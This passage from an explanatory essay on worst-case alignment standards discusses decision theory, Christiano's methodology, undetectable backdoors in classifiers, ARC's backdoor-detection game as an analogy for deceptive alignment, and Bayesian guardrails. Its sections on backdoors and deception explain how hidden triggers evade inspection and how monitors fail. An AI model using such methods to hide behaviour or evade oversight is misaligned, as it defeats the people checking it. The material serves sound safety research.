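Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, defends Rawls differently. He argues that the real disagreement between Rawls and Harsanyi was over moral ideals, not decision theory. On his account, each man's choice to include or exclude probabilities expresses his ideals, so excluding them isn't a mistake. Rawls's model represents autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality, while Harsanyi's represents impersonality.

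That may be a good defence of Rawls, but it doesn't carry over to alignment. In a society, somebody lives in the worst position and could complain about principles that sacrificed them to benefit others. Only one of the worlds consistent with the training data is real, and nobody lives in the rest, so a researcher who gives an improbable world little weight isn't being unfair to its inhabitants.

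Another of Rawls's reasons applies better to AI alignment. He thought that people would not risk a basic standard of living for gains above it. Developers might similarly think that once an AI is aligned and competitive, further improvements are worth little compared with the danger of losing control of it. This would explain why the standard has a minimum score and ignores anything above it. But that view is a judgement about how much the outcomes are worth, so a person could express it in the utilities and still use probabilities.

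Savage's view of these rules also changed. Savage (1972) listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of frequentist statistics, the school that defines probability as long-run frequency. By then he thought careful study of the school's own ideas led almost inevitably to personal probabilities.

### Old bets and unwelcome news

The example of the road is not a problem for Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, but critics object to it on other grounds. In *The ambiguity aversion literature* (2009), Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein reject the view that the common choices in Ellsberg's experiment are rational responses to ambiguity. They argue that if these choices were rational, it would also be rational to let irrelevant sunk costs affect a decision, or to avoid information, and most economists would call both absurd.

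The three-colour urn can illustrate both problems. Suppose you prefer a bet on red to a bet on black. Then you learn that you have an old bet on yellow, worth $100, which you can't cancel. Adding it turns the choice between bets I and II into the choice between bets III and IV, and you now prefer black, so a bet you can no longer affect has changed your decision.

To see the problem about information, suppose you hold bet IV, on black or yellow. Someone offers to tell you whether the ball is yellow and then let you switch to bet III, on red or yellow. If the ball is yellow, you win either way. If it isn't, you update each of your priors, and the probability of black is now between 0 and 2/3, while the probability of red is between 1/3 and 1. Since you judge each bet by its lowest value, you switch to III. But before hearing anything, you valued IV at $67 and III at $33. If you foresee that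 the news would make you switch, you should be willing to pay up to $33 not to hear it.

Both objections have replies. The old bet matters to someone who cares how sure they can be of their total winnings, because black and yellow together have a known probability. This is the hedging that the axiom of uncertainty aversion allows. The news would do no harm if you committed in advance to keeping IV whatever you heard. But this helps only people who can bind themselves, and it is still strange that they should have to protect their plan from their own later judgement.

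Al-Najjar and Weinstein also object, in an earlier draft called *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, that the "beliefs" in these theories have little to do with what economists and game theorists normally mean by the word. A set of priors inferred from choices may reflect a dislike of uncertainty as well as beliefs, so if a development team picks C, an observer can't easily tell whether its members think world 3 might well be real. This makes it hard to use the rule to settle an argument about which worlds deserve attention.

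However, the two economists concede in *Rejoinder* (2009) that their opponents Gilboa, Schmeidler and Truman Bewley exposed real weaknesses in the standard approach, which doesn't explain what makes beliefs reasonable or how people should form them. Telling a researcher to use a personal probability doesn't help if they have no idea how a future network will generalise, because writing down 2% doesn't make the number reliable.

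The worst-case standard avoids the problem about information, because new evidence can only shrink the set of admitted worlds, which never makes a passing method fail. A developer who relied on the standard would therefore never have a reason to refuse the result of a safety test. Plain maximin has the same advantage, because it considers only which worlds remain possible and uses no probabilities that new evidence could shift. But neither can take account of evidence that makes a bad world much less likely without ruling it out.

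### What to study and what to deploy

The choice between A, B and C looks different to a researcher searching for a method than to a developer about to release an AI. The developer has to pick from the options that exist, including waiting, and may not be able to undo the choice. A researcher who picks a disappointing project loses some time, and others in the field can meanwhile work on something else.

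A method can therefore be worth looking for even if nobody would use it on today's evidence. Suppose that failure scores −1,000, building nothing scores 0, and the best estimate of world 3's probability is 2%. If developers had to choose now, B's expected score would be 66 and C's would be 40. But suppose they will get new evidence before they choose, with a 90% chance that it rules out world 3 and a 10% chance that it raises world 3's probability to 20%, which keeps the average at 2%.

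If the evidence is good, they deploy B, with an expected score of 87.8. If it is bad, B's expected score is about −130, so without C they build nothing and get 0. With C available they get 40 instead. The two plans are worth

$$0.9 \times 87.8 + 0.1 \times 0 \approx 79 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.9 \times 87.8 + 0.1 \times 40 \approx 83$$

Having C in reserve adds 4 points, although developers will probably never use it. If a research project has a one in four chance of finding C, the project is worth 1 point before subtracting its cost. This calculation uses ordinary expected utility, without maximin or ambiguity aversion, and it matches Christiano's description of ARC's work as a backup plan. It gives some researchers a reason to work on methods that would succeed in bad worlds, but whether that work is worthwhile depends on its chance of success and what else they could do.

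The calculation also shows why a researcher's reasons for using the standard don't transfer to deployment. A research group can adopt a strict pass mark because it produces clear problems and new ideas, and can drop it if it stops doing so. Developers need to know how good each available option is. They couldn't rely on a pass on paper alone, because the researchers might have left out a world that matters, and they would sometimes have reason to deploy a method that fails. Suppose that C hasn't been found and a rival will deploy A unless the developers deploy B. On the original probabilities, B's expected score is −21 and A's is −230, so deploying B is better, even though both methods fail the standard.

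## The objection that no method can pass

Some critics doubt that any workable method can meet the worst-case standard, so they expect alignment researchers to remain in the position of developers who can choose only between methods A and B. In *My research methodology*, Christiano reports that many people think he has set himself an impossible task, because they believe any algorithm will surely produce an egregiously misaligned AI under some conditions.

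Jacob Steinhardt expects most worst-case assumptions to make the problem entirely impossible. He wrote his doctoral thesis on such assumptions and doesn't reject all of them, but he thinks they usually add a lot of difficulty. He is more optimistic that assumptions grounded in experiments will hold far beyond present systems. One of his examples is a project at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to make language models robust against hostile inputs. He expected full robustness to be impossible with the techniques then available, and he expected even a fairly restricted attacker to succeed unless the developers gave up accuracy on ordinary tests. He liked the project anyway because he thought people would learn from trying.

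### Two unseen questions, four worlds

Steinhardt's general reason is the no-free-lunch theorem, which is really a family of results. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that if a search algorithm does better than average on one class of problems, its performance on another class offsets the gain. A similar result holds for prediction. Suppose the training data leave $k$ inputs uncovered, and the right answer to each is yes or no. There are $2^k$ ways to fill in the answers, and all of them fit the data. For any predictor $g$, the share of right answers, averaged over every possible truth $f$, is

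$$\frac{1}{2^k}\sum_{f}\ \frac{1}{k}\sum_{x} \mathbf{1}\big[g(x) = f(x)\big] = \frac{1}{2}$$

because on each input exactly half of the possible truths agree with whatever $g$ answers.

With two unseen inputs there are four worlds:

| World | Right answers | Number right if the predictor answers "yes, no" | Number right if it answers "yes, yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes, yes | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | yes, no | 2 | 1 |
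| 3 | no, yes | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | no, no | 1 | 0 |

Any fixed predictor is fully right in one world and fully wrong in another. Guessing at random doesn't help much, since with two unseen inputs it has only a one in four chance of being fully right, whichever world is real. With 20 unseen inputs there are over a million worlds, and a fixed predictor is still fully right in just one.

The same thing happens if the two inputs are situations that training left out, and in each an AI either does what its developers intend or betrays them. Four kinds of model then fit the training data, and only one is safe in both situations. If, for every training method, the admitted worlds include one in which the method produces one of the other three, then every method has a counterexample and no method the builder could propose would pass.

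Prediction works in practice because the real world is regular, and successful learning procedures favour functions with the same kinds of regularity. Most of the $2^k$ possible truths have no pattern. A method's defender therefore has to say which regularities the method relies on, but a breaker who admits every world that fits the data rules out any such answer.

### The best worst case may still be bad

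Worst-case assumptions are attractive partly because they are simple to reason about. A commenter on Shlegeris's post called the worst case the second-simplest assumption anyone can make, after assuming that the problem never comes up. This seems hard to reconcile with Steinhardt's view that worst-case problems are usually impossible.

The alignment researcher David Dalrymple resolved the conflict by distinguishing two tasks. The first is to find the method whose worst score is highest, as maximin requires. In the table, every fixed predictor has a worst score of zero, so all of them are optimal. Dalrymple concluded that the no-free-lunch theorems make this task too easy, because even brute-force search counts as optimal. The worst case is also simpler to work with than an average, because a method's worst score depends on a single world, while its average depends on every world with a positive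 probability.

The second task is to find a method whose worst score reaches a fixed mark. A method's worst score can't be higher than its average:

$$\min_{w \in W} u(M, w) \ \le\ \mathbb{E}_w\big[u(M, w)\big]$$

So any method that reaches the mark in the worst case also reaches it on average, but the reverse is not true. Method B averaged 79 against a mark of 30, but failed because it scored 0 in world 3. Dalrymple agreed that reaching the mark in the worst case is harder than reaching it on average and, in machine learning, typically impossible. Christiano's standard requires success in the worst case. Its simple test worlds make failures easy to find, but they don't make a passing method any more likely to exist.

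### Avoiding betrayal instead of error

One reply to Steinhardt in the same discussion was that the answer depends on the goal. Nobody can guarantee good predictions in the worst case, but aiming for low regret makes sense.

Regret here means the number of extra mistakes a predictor makes compared with the best of a fixed group of advisers. Suppose ten advisers each answer a yes-or-no question every day for 10,000 days. The predictor gives each adviser a weight, all equal at first. Each day it picks an adviser at random, with probability proportional to weight, and copies that adviser's answer. It then cuts the weight of every adviser who was wrong by about 4%. With $N$ advisers and $T$ days, and the best size of cut, a standard result is that

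$$\text{expected mistakes} \ \le\ \text{mistakes of the best adviser} + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,T \ln N}$$

The last term is about 107 here, or roughly one extra mistake every three months. The guarantee holds even if an opponent who knows the procedure, but not its random choices, decides each day which answers are correct.

This is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorem, because low regret is a much weaker requirement than accuracy. The predictor only has to do nearly as well as the best adviser, who may be terrible. If the right answers are coin flips, all ten advisers will be wrong about half the time, and so will the predictor. The guarantee also becomes useless if the group contains an adviser for every possible sequence of answers. Then $N = 2^T$, and the bound on extra mistakes is about $0.59\,T$, which is more than the $0.5\,T$ mistakes expected from guessing.

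The person who replied hoped that avoiding betrayal is a similarly modest goal, and that keeping a robot from deliberately murdering you would be a sensible thing to ask for even in the worst case. They added that it remained to be seen whether this was feasible.

The goal is probably more modest. A predictor in the table fails because it doesn't know the answer, but in the diamond problem a wrong answer counts as a failure only if the system knew better. An AI that can't tell whether the diamond is safe can say so, and that answer is honest in all four worlds. The theorem therefore doesn't show that honest reporting is impossible.

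But the theorem about regret doesn't show that honesty is possible either. It only limits the total number of extra mistakes over many days, and 107 extra mistakes could include one that hands control to a hostile AI. The predictor also follows a short procedure that a person wrote, so we know it isn't secretly doing something else, which is what we would need to find out about a trained network.

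### Malicious files and falling bridges

Christiano is optimistic partly because he sees egregious misalignment as an extreme and somewhat strange failure that people should be able to avoid however the empirical facts turn out. A critic in the comments found this description bizarre, since both agreed that misalignment is the default result of optimising strongly for almost anything. The critic also worried that newcomers would conclude that a developer has to do something unusual to cause it. Christiano reworded the description but kept his view.

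He explained it with an example from computer security. Suppose unzipping a malicious file makes a computer record every keystroke and send the record to a stranger. He would call this a strange and extreme failure too, one that well-written code should avoid whatever is true about compression. In a sense it is also the default, because it happens to programmers who take no precautions. He thinks few failures are so clearly different from what people want that there is hope of avoiding them even in the worst case. He added that this doesn't make such failures easy to avoid.

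The critic's original complaint compared misalignment with a common security bug, and said the difference is that nobody can yet show in detail how code that avoids misalignment would work. Another commenter argued that most possible bridge designs would fall down, but new bridges usually stay up because engineers don't choose designs at random. Likewise, most possible AI designs being dangerous doesn't mean that people will build a dangerous one. The critic answered that this argument depends on somebody being able to sketch a bridge that stands. A third person noted that bridges fell down quite often for thousands of years, before engineers had exact models.

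Christiano sees bridges and unzipping programs differently. On whether people should be able to design a bridge that stands even in the worst case, he says his gut reaction would be "why would that be possible?" As one commenter pointed out, a heavy enough load will bring down any bridge. A correct unzipping program, however, can handle every file safely, including files that nobody has thought of.

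The commenter who made the point about loads still found it trivial to describe misalignment that way, since the result of pulling the pin on a grenade and sitting on it is also extreme and preventable. Christiano replied that it isn't trivial unless the only way to prevent misalignment is not to run AI at all. He claimed that the failure seems preventable, and that this intuition doesn't seem to depend on how the empirical facts turn out.

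The software comparison shows that success in every case is a coherent goal for some kinds of failure. It gives less reason to expect success with neural networks, because programmers write an unzipping program line by line and can reason about each line, while training finds a network's parameters without anyone writing them. The critic's complaint therefore applies to neural networks, and Christiano partly agrees, since he counts feasibility among his biggest concerns about his own method.

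### Narrowing the set by assumption

If no method passes, the simplest fix is to consider fewer worlds. How many must be excluded depends on the pass mark. If a predictor must be right on both unseen inputs, none passes until only one world is left. If one right answer out of two is enough, the predictor that answers "yes, no" passes once world 3 is excluded, though neither the lower pass mark nor the exclusion would be enough alone.

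Christiano allows this step, but the commenter who designed an agent with three safety interlocks thinks the field is far too reluctant to take it. He blames a habit from machine learning, where researchers by default assume nothing about the function they want a model to approximate. For an AI that acts in the world, the most important such function describes its surroundings, so researchers with this habit won't assume, for example, that a powerful oversight body will help keep the AI aligned.

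In one paper, Steinhardt tried a version of this approach by making as few statistical assumptions as he could and assuming the worst about everything else. He says the statistical assumptions weren't really reasonable, so the method was far too brittle in practice.

### Reading the model instead of its answers

The no-free-lunch argument also assumes that the predictor can learn only from answers, but developers have the complete model as well. In the example with inputs 1, 2 and 3, the formulas $y = x$ and $y = x + (x-1)(x-2)(x-3)$ give the same outputs on the data, but anyone who reads them can see that they differ.

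An alignment method may therefore inspect the network's internals, or adjust training based on what it finds there. Two worlds in which the models give identical outputs during training then count as different, and one method can succeed in both by acting differently in each. If developers could always detect a dangerous tendency from the parameters, the four-worlds argument would no longer apply.

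However, a million parameters are much harder to read than a short formula. Researchers have formalized this difficulty by studying backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden feature that makes a model behave differently on certain inputs, called triggers, while it behaves normally on almost all others.

### Backdoors that inspection can't find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that hires an outside company to train a program for approving loans. Shafi Goldwasser had helped to define secrecy for encryption forty years earlier, and the definitions here have a similar form. The honest training procedure returns a classifier $h$, which answers $-1$ or $1$. A dishonest company instead returns a classifier $\tilde h$ and keeps a secret key. Whoever has the key can take any application $x$ and find a nearly identical one,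 $x'$, with

$$\tilde h(x') = -\tilde h(x)$$

so the company could sell rejected applicants a tiny change that gets them a loan. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell $\tilde h$ from an honestly trained $h$. "Efficient" means that the running time is at most polynomial in the size of the classifier.

The first of the paper's two main results assumes that the inspector can see the model's answer to any input but can't look inside the model. If secure digital signatures exist, a dishonest trainer can put a backdoor into any model, and no efficient inspector without the key can find even one input on which the altered model and the original differ. Seeing some inputs that trigger the backdoor doesn't help anyone make new ones. The altered model is about as accurate as the original, so the bank's tests on held-out data wouldn't reveal the backdoor.

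The second result is more important for the reply about internals, because the inspector sees the parameters, the training data and the random numbers that the trainer says it used. The trainer must run the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and can tamper only with the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that backdoors can still be undetectable for a learning method called random Fourier features, if certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. They prove a similar result for simple networks with one hidden layer, under a different hardness assumption.

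These theorems don't cover large modern networks trained in the usual way, and they involve a person who cheats using a secret key. But they refute the general claim that a competent inspector with a complete description of a model can always find a hidden behaviour, because no efficient inspector can make use of the difference between the honest and altered models.

Suppose a training algorithm produced classifiers that were perfectly robust to small hostile changes to their inputs. If the algorithm allowed an undetectable backdoor, there would also be a classifier that a tiny change could fool on *every* input, and no efficient test could distinguish it from a robust one.

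Goldwasser and colleagues consider some remedies that don't require detecting the backdoor. The bank could demand proof that the company ran the training correctly with truly random numbers, though this takes the company much more work than the training itself. It could train the model a little further, but the backdoors based on signatures can survive that. Or it could add random noise to each application before the model sees it, which works only if the bank knows roughly how large the secret changes are.

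The first remedy would not help with the failure that worries Christiano. His developers run the training themselves and have no reason to think they ran it incorrectly, but they doubt whether correct training produces a model they can trust.

### A game with a random trigger

An inspector who must examine a model in the abstract has a harder job than a monitor that sees each input as it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied the monitor's job at ARC. They define it by a game between an attacker and a defender, who both know which class of functions $\mathcal{F}$ the model comes from:

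1. The attacker chooses a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of inputs and an original function $f$ from the class.
2. Chance picks a trigger $x^*$ from $\mathcal{D}$.
3. The attacker chooses a second function $f^*$ from the class, which must differ from $f$ at the trigger but on no more than a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, each with a 50% chance, and has to say which.

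The defender sees the complete function and can draw more random inputs. To count as a defence, a strategy must win with high probability against every attacker, including one who knows the strategy.

Defence is possible in this game, which assumes the worst about nearly everything else, only because the trigger in step 2 is random. Without that randomness, defence fails even for a very simple class, the functions that answer "yes" to exactly one input and "no" to all others. If the attacker could see the trigger before choosing $f$, it could pick an original that returns "yes" only at the trigger and an altered function that returns "yes" only at some other random input. Whichever function the defender received, its one "yes" would be at a random input unrelated to the input the defender was given, so the defender could only guess.

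For a defender with unlimited computing time, the result depends on the class's VC dimension $d$ (named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis). This is the largest number of inputs on which the class contains a function for every possible combination of answers. In the table of four worlds, all four combinations were possible on two inputs, so $d$ was 2. Christiano and colleagues prove that the highest probability of winning that a defender can guarantee, as $d$ grows, is

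$$\max\Big(\tfrac{1}{2},\ 1 - \Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\Big)$$

where $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor".

To win, the defender takes the function's answers on a limited number of random inputs and uses a learning algorithm to predict, from those alone, what the answer at the suspicious input should be. The sample is small enough that it probably contains no altered answers. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and raises the alarm if most of the predictions disagree with the function's answer. With $d = 100$ and $\varepsilon$ of one in a million, each sample has about 200,000 inputs, and the proof gives a winning probability of about 99.85%. With $\varepsilon$ of one in a thousand, each sample can have only about 200 inputs, and the proof gives no guarantee.

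The no-free-lunch problem returns if the class contains every function. With $n$ equally likely inputs, $d = n$, and changing a single answer gives $\varepsilon = 1/n$, so $d\,\varepsilon = 1$. If an attacker starts from a random function and flips one answer, the result is another random function, so the defender cannot tell that it was altered. A defence is possible only if the class is limited enough for an altered function to look unusual.

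### When the defender has limited time

The strategy of learning and voting takes exponential time in its general form. Christiano and colleagues show that if an efficient algorithm can learn the functions in a class from examples, then an efficient defender can protect the class. The defender uses the same strategy but learns with the efficient algorithm.

But they also prove a negative result for the class of all polynomial-size Boolean circuits, which are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates that don't grow too fast with the length $n$ of the input. Under two assumptions from cryptography, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than a coin flip, even though the attacker changes the answer to only one of $2^n$ inputs. The assumptions are that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and that efficient indistinguishability obfuscation exists. This kind of obfuscation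 rewrites a circuit so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two circuits with the same behaviour it started as.

A defender with unlimited time would almost always win the same game. The VC dimension of such circuits is at most polynomial in $n$, so multiplying it by $2^{-n}$ gives a tiny number. The circuit therefore contains evidence of tampering, and the only difficulty is finding it in a reasonable time.

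For some classes, defence can be much faster than learning. A decision tree is evaluated by answering a series of yes-or-no questions about an input, with each answer determining which branch to follow, until an endpoint gives the final answer. If all inputs are equally likely, the chance of reaching a particular endpoint that is $k$ questions deep is $2^{-k}$. In a tree with 1,000 endpoints, a random input therefore has less than a one in a thousand chance of needing 20 or more questions.

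Suppose evaluating the original tree on the trigger takes $a$ questions and evaluating the altered tree takes $b$. The two trees also give different results on every input with the same answers to those questions, and such inputs make up at least $2^{-(a+b)}$ of all inputs. If the trees may differ on no more than $2^{-40}$ of inputs, then $a + b$ is at least 40, so at least one tree must use 20 or more questions. The original tree almost never uses that many on a random trigger, so the altered tree almost always does. The defender can therefore win over 99.9% of the time by counting the questions used on the input it receives and raising the alarm if there are 20 or more.

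Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it relies on how the function computes its answer, without running the function on any other input. ARC hopes to do the same for neural networks, on a larger scale, by finding explanations of their behaviour.

Such defences are hard to design for richer classes. One idea for formulas made of logic gates is to look for gates that receive an unusual pattern of inputs. Thomas Read found a formula that defeats this check. It differs from a much simpler formula on a single input, yet every gate in it receives each pattern on at least one in eight random inputs. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form makes the rare event visible again, so a defender might have to rewrite a formula before inspecting it. The paper leaves open whether efficient defenders can protect circuits with few layers of gates.

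### From planted backdoors to learned deception

ARC studied the game as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which a model cooperates when it detects signs that it is in training and stops when those signs are missing. Here $f$ is a fully cooperative model, $f^*$ is the deceptive model, $\mathcal{D}$ is the training distribution, and $x^*$ is an input on which $f^*$ does not cooperate.

Christiano and colleagues themselves point out a flaw in the analogy. The attacker in the game must work with a random trigger, but training does not have to. A deceptive model's trigger depends on the network's design and its training data, so it might be the sort of input that a defender's sample handles badly. They are also dissatisfied with defences based on learning, because a similar learning process produced the deception. If a second model trained on the first one's answers learns the same deceptive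 behaviour, the two will agree and the deception will go undetected. A mechanistic defence might do better, because it could look for the part of the model that detects whether the model is in training.

The negative result for circuits also applies less directly than it may seem, because ordinary training is unlikely to produce a cryptographically obfuscated network. Training might well produce a network that is obscure in an informal way, and people already find trained networks hard to reverse-engineer. But developers have the data and the whole history of the training run, while the defender in the game receives only the finished function. In the proof about circuits, a defender who had one extra piece of information from the construction, the attacker's original key, could find the trigger easily.

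A defender may not need to detect whether a model has been altered. Christiano and colleagues describe concurrent work by Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2024), in which the defender can only query a possibly altered model and must produce answers that are accurate on average. Goldwasser and colleagues found efficient ways to do this for functions that are almost linear or almost polynomial. Accuracy on average would be enough to repair a loan classifier, but it falls well short of a guarantee that a model won't act harmfully in rare cases.

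### How far the objection reaches

Steinhardt's objection is decisive if the standard admits every world that fits the training data and developers can judge a model only by its outputs, because no method can pass under those conditions. Christiano's standard avoids the objection because it counts only knowing betrayal as failure, lets developers look inside the model, and excludes worlds that contradict a stated assumption.

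However, the ARC report on the diamond requires success in any case that is logically and physically possible, and no law of logic or physics prevents training from finding the worst model that fits the training data. Taken literally, that wording again rules out every method. Christiano and his co-authors avoid this by refusing to count a reporter that suddenly starts answering "banana", on the grounds that training wouldn't plausibly find it. So a method can meet the standard only if researchers make some judgements about what training is likely to produce, which is the kind of judgement the standard was meant to avoid.

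Whether any method passes the more reasonable version is still open. In *My research methodology*, Christiano estimated a 25–50% chance of finding a strategy that at least looks as if it works. He based this on a "soup of optimistic intuitions", including that people in mathematics and theoretical computer science surprisingly often either solve a problem or come to understand clearly why they can't.

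If he has many stories about how particular algorithms fail and no new algorithms, he tries to combine the stories into one account of why alignment might be impossible. He regards this as a second way for his work to succeed. The account would describe a simple situation in which misalignment looks inevitable and show what further assumptions any working method would need. A commenter suggested also using it to argue that people shouldn't build AI in ways that make misalignment certain or very hard to prevent.

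The same commenter quoted advice from Nancy Lynch, a computer scientist known for impossibility proofs about networks of computers. When she and her colleagues got stuck trying to prove a task impossible, they switched to trying to do it, and vice versa, because a task that looks impossible sometimes has an algorithm. The theorem about circuits has already led to a similar switch. It rules out an efficient defender who sees only the finished function, so Christiano and colleagues proposed new versions of the game in which the defender also learns something about how the function came to be.

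## Standards between the worst case and the average case

If researchers already have to judge what training is likely to produce, they could build those judgements into the standard. Smoothed analysis does something similar for algorithms, and Demski's coins do it for the builder-and-breaker game. The other main proposals are to tolerate a small share of failures, to set aside improbable worlds, to prove safety relative to a model of the world, and to combine a theorem with assumptions that developers have to check.

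### A small share of failures

Guarantees in learning theory usually allow the model to be wrong on a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs, and allow a probability $\delta$ that the guarantee is false because the examples happened to be misleading. If a tester draws $m$ cases at random, a model that fails on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of cases will handle all of them correctly with probability below $(1-\varepsilon)^m$. To rule out a failure rate above one in 1,000 with 99% confidence, the tester therefore needs 4,603 cases without a failure.

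It takes more examples to get the same guarantee from the training data, because training picks a model that fits them. If there are $N$ models to pick from, the chance that any model with an error rate above $\varepsilon$ fits all $m$ examples is at most

$$N(1-\varepsilon)^m$$

If each model takes 1,000 bits to describe, $N$ is $2^{1000}$ and developers need about 700,000 examples.

This bound covers every model that fits the data, so it holds whichever one training produces. In that respect it is a worst-case guarantee over the same models that worry Christiano. But it limits only the share of errors on inputs from the same source as the training examples. The human simulator meets it if none of those examples involves tampering that people can't spot.

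*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) uses self-driving cars to show what road tests assume. If a car covers a million miles without failing, concluding that it probably fails less than once per million miles assumes that later driving conditions will resemble those in the test. Human drivers might become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them, and the old result would no longer apply. The inference is weak even if conditions stay the same, because a car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37% chance of driving a million miles without failing. The paper adds that a system able to recognise tests would also break the assumption that tests resemble real use.

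Even a low failure rate may be too high. At one failure in 1,000, an AI that takes a million actions fails about 1,000 times, and the guarantee puts no limit on how bad those failures are.

### Leaving out improbable worlds

Another standard keeps the worst-case rule but applies it only to reasonably probable worlds. In the invented table of three methods, the worlds have probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Suppose a method has to succeed in every world at least 0.2 times as probable as the most probable one. World 2 is 0.29 times as probable as world 1, so it counts, but world 3, at 0.14, does not. Method B now passes, with scores of 90 and 80 in the two remaining worlds. If the threshold is 0.1 instead, world 3 counts again and only method C passes.

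With the higher cut, B passes despite a 10% chance of egregious misalignment. Such a cut can exclude even more of the probability. If one world had a probability of 0.3 and fourteen others had 0.05 each, a cut of 0.2 would exclude those fourteen, which total 70%.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, avoid this problem by setting a threshold $\beta$ for the total probability of the worlds considered. Their idealised agent ranks its models of the world by their probability given its observations, and keeps the most probable until their combined probability exceeds $\beta$. It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models. With $\beta = 0.8$ it would keep worlds 1 and 2 in the table, and with $\beta = 0.95$ it would keep all three. This rule resembles Gilboa and Schmeidler's, with a set of worlds in place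 of a set of priors.

An agent this pessimistic would rarely try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, which may be a person or a policy known to be safe. The agent sometimes lets the mentor choose, and always does so if its own best worst-case value is zero. They prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that it asks the mentor for help less and less often.

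Their safety result concerns any event $E$ that has never happened. Let $\mu$ be the true world, and let $\mu_E$ be a world that is identical until $E$ happens, after which every reward is zero. No observation can distinguish the two before $E$ happens, so $\mu_E$ always remains a fixed fraction $c_E$ as probable as $\mu$. If $\beta$ is high enough, the agent keeps $\mu_E$ in its set, and any action that causes $E$ has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then does something else or asks the mentor. If $w(\mu)$ is the probability it gave the true world at the start, the probability that it never causes $E$ for the first time without the mentor is at least

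$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)}$$

The world $\mu_E$ is much like a breaker's story, since it fits all the data so far but the next new step is a disaster. The designers don't have to think of the story themselves, or even be able to describe $E$, as long as the computation that checks for $E$ isn't too complex.

However, the guarantee requires a lot of pessimism. If $c_E\, w(\mu)$ is one in 100,000, the agent needs a $\beta$ of 0.9999999 to have a 99% chance of not causing $E$. The theorem applies equally to good events, so an agent this cautious might not produce a new cure unless the mentor took the first step. Cohen and Hutter also assume that the true world is among the agent's models, and they have no practical way to compute the probabilities when that set is large.

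### The most worried member of the committee

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues use a similar idea for a guardrail that blocks an AI's actions if they might be too dangerous. They imagine a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which. A majority vote could overrule that member, but if the committee adopts the highest estimate any member gives for the chance of harm, that estimate can't be lower than the correct member's.

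Bengio and colleagues rank theories by probability and keep a theory if its probability is at least $\alpha$ times the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. In the table, the ratio of these two probabilities is $0.2/0.9$, or 0.22, for world 2 and 0.1 for world 3. B therefore again passes when $\alpha$ is 0.2, which excludes world 3, and fails when $\alpha$ is 0.1, which keeps it.

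They prove that if $\alpha$ is less than $\delta$ times the prior probability of the true theory $\tau^*$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, at every time and for every action,

$$P(\text{harm} \mid \tau^*) \ \le\ \max_{\tau \text{ kept}} P(\text{harm} \mid \tau)$$

This works because the true theory generates the data. Unlucky data may lower the theory's probability for a while, but the chance that this probability ever falls below $\delta$ times its starting value is at most $\delta$. To set $\alpha$, developers need a lower limit on the true theory's prior probability, even though they don't know which theory is true.

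Bengio and colleagues tried the guardrail in a game with ten options. Each option has ten yes-or-no features, and its average payoff is the number of its features that are on a hidden list. A payoff above a threshold causes an explosion that ends the game. All 1,024 possible lists are equally likely at first, so the theorem gives a 95% guarantee only if $\alpha$ is below about 0.00005. Over 10,000 games, the guardrail rejected almost every action when $\alpha$ was close to 0, which prevented most explosions but earned little. When $\alpha$ was close to 1, it rarely intervened, and explosions were frequent. In between, it did about as well as a guardrail that averaged over the theories. The experiment therefore gives little reason to expect a setting that is both useful and covered by the proof.

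The limit also applies to one action at a time. If a guardrail allows actions with a 10% chance of harm, an agent that takes 25 of them has a 93% chance of causing harm at least once.

Bengio and colleagues discuss a problem very similar to the SmartVault problem. One theory predicts when harm occurs, and another predicts when the sensors record harm. They make the same predictions while the sensors work, so the data can't separate them. If the sensors fail, the data favour the wrong theory. But a small enough $\alpha$ keeps both theories until then, and if the true theory counts tampering with the sensors as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt. This is a good answer for an ideal guardrail, but a practical one would probably use a trained network to estimate the probabilities. Bengio and colleagues say it is an open problem how to ensure that the agent hasn't learned to exploit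 the network's errors.

Both results concern uncertainty about an agent's surroundings. To judge training methods the same way, researchers would have to assign prior probabilities to the ways a network might generalise.

### Proof relative to a model of the world

Dalrymple and colleagues want developers of dangerous AI to provide a quantitative guarantee, as makers of aircraft and medical devices must. Their proposal has three parts: a world model, which describes how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification, which defines acceptable effects, and a verifier, which checks the AI against both. In a simple version, with a set of world models $\mathcal{W}$, the verifier has to prove that

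$$P_w(\text{the AI violates the specification}) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } w \in \mathcal{W}$$

If the proof covers everything the AI might output, even a deceptive AI can violate the specification only by doing something the world model gets wrong. This is true however developers produced the AI, and whether or not anyone can interpret it.

World models range from level 0 to level 5. At level 0 there is no explicit model. At level 3, human experts fully check cause-and-effect models, and at level 4 the models are provably faithful simplifications of physical law. At level 5, the specification must hold in every possible world. This resembles Christiano's standard, but the worlds are possible environments for a given AI, whereas Christiano's are possible results of training it.

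Errors in a world model accumulate. If the model is wrong with probability at most one in 10,000 at each step, a proof that covers 1,000 steps justifies about 90% confidence, but one that covers 10,000 steps justifies only about 37%.

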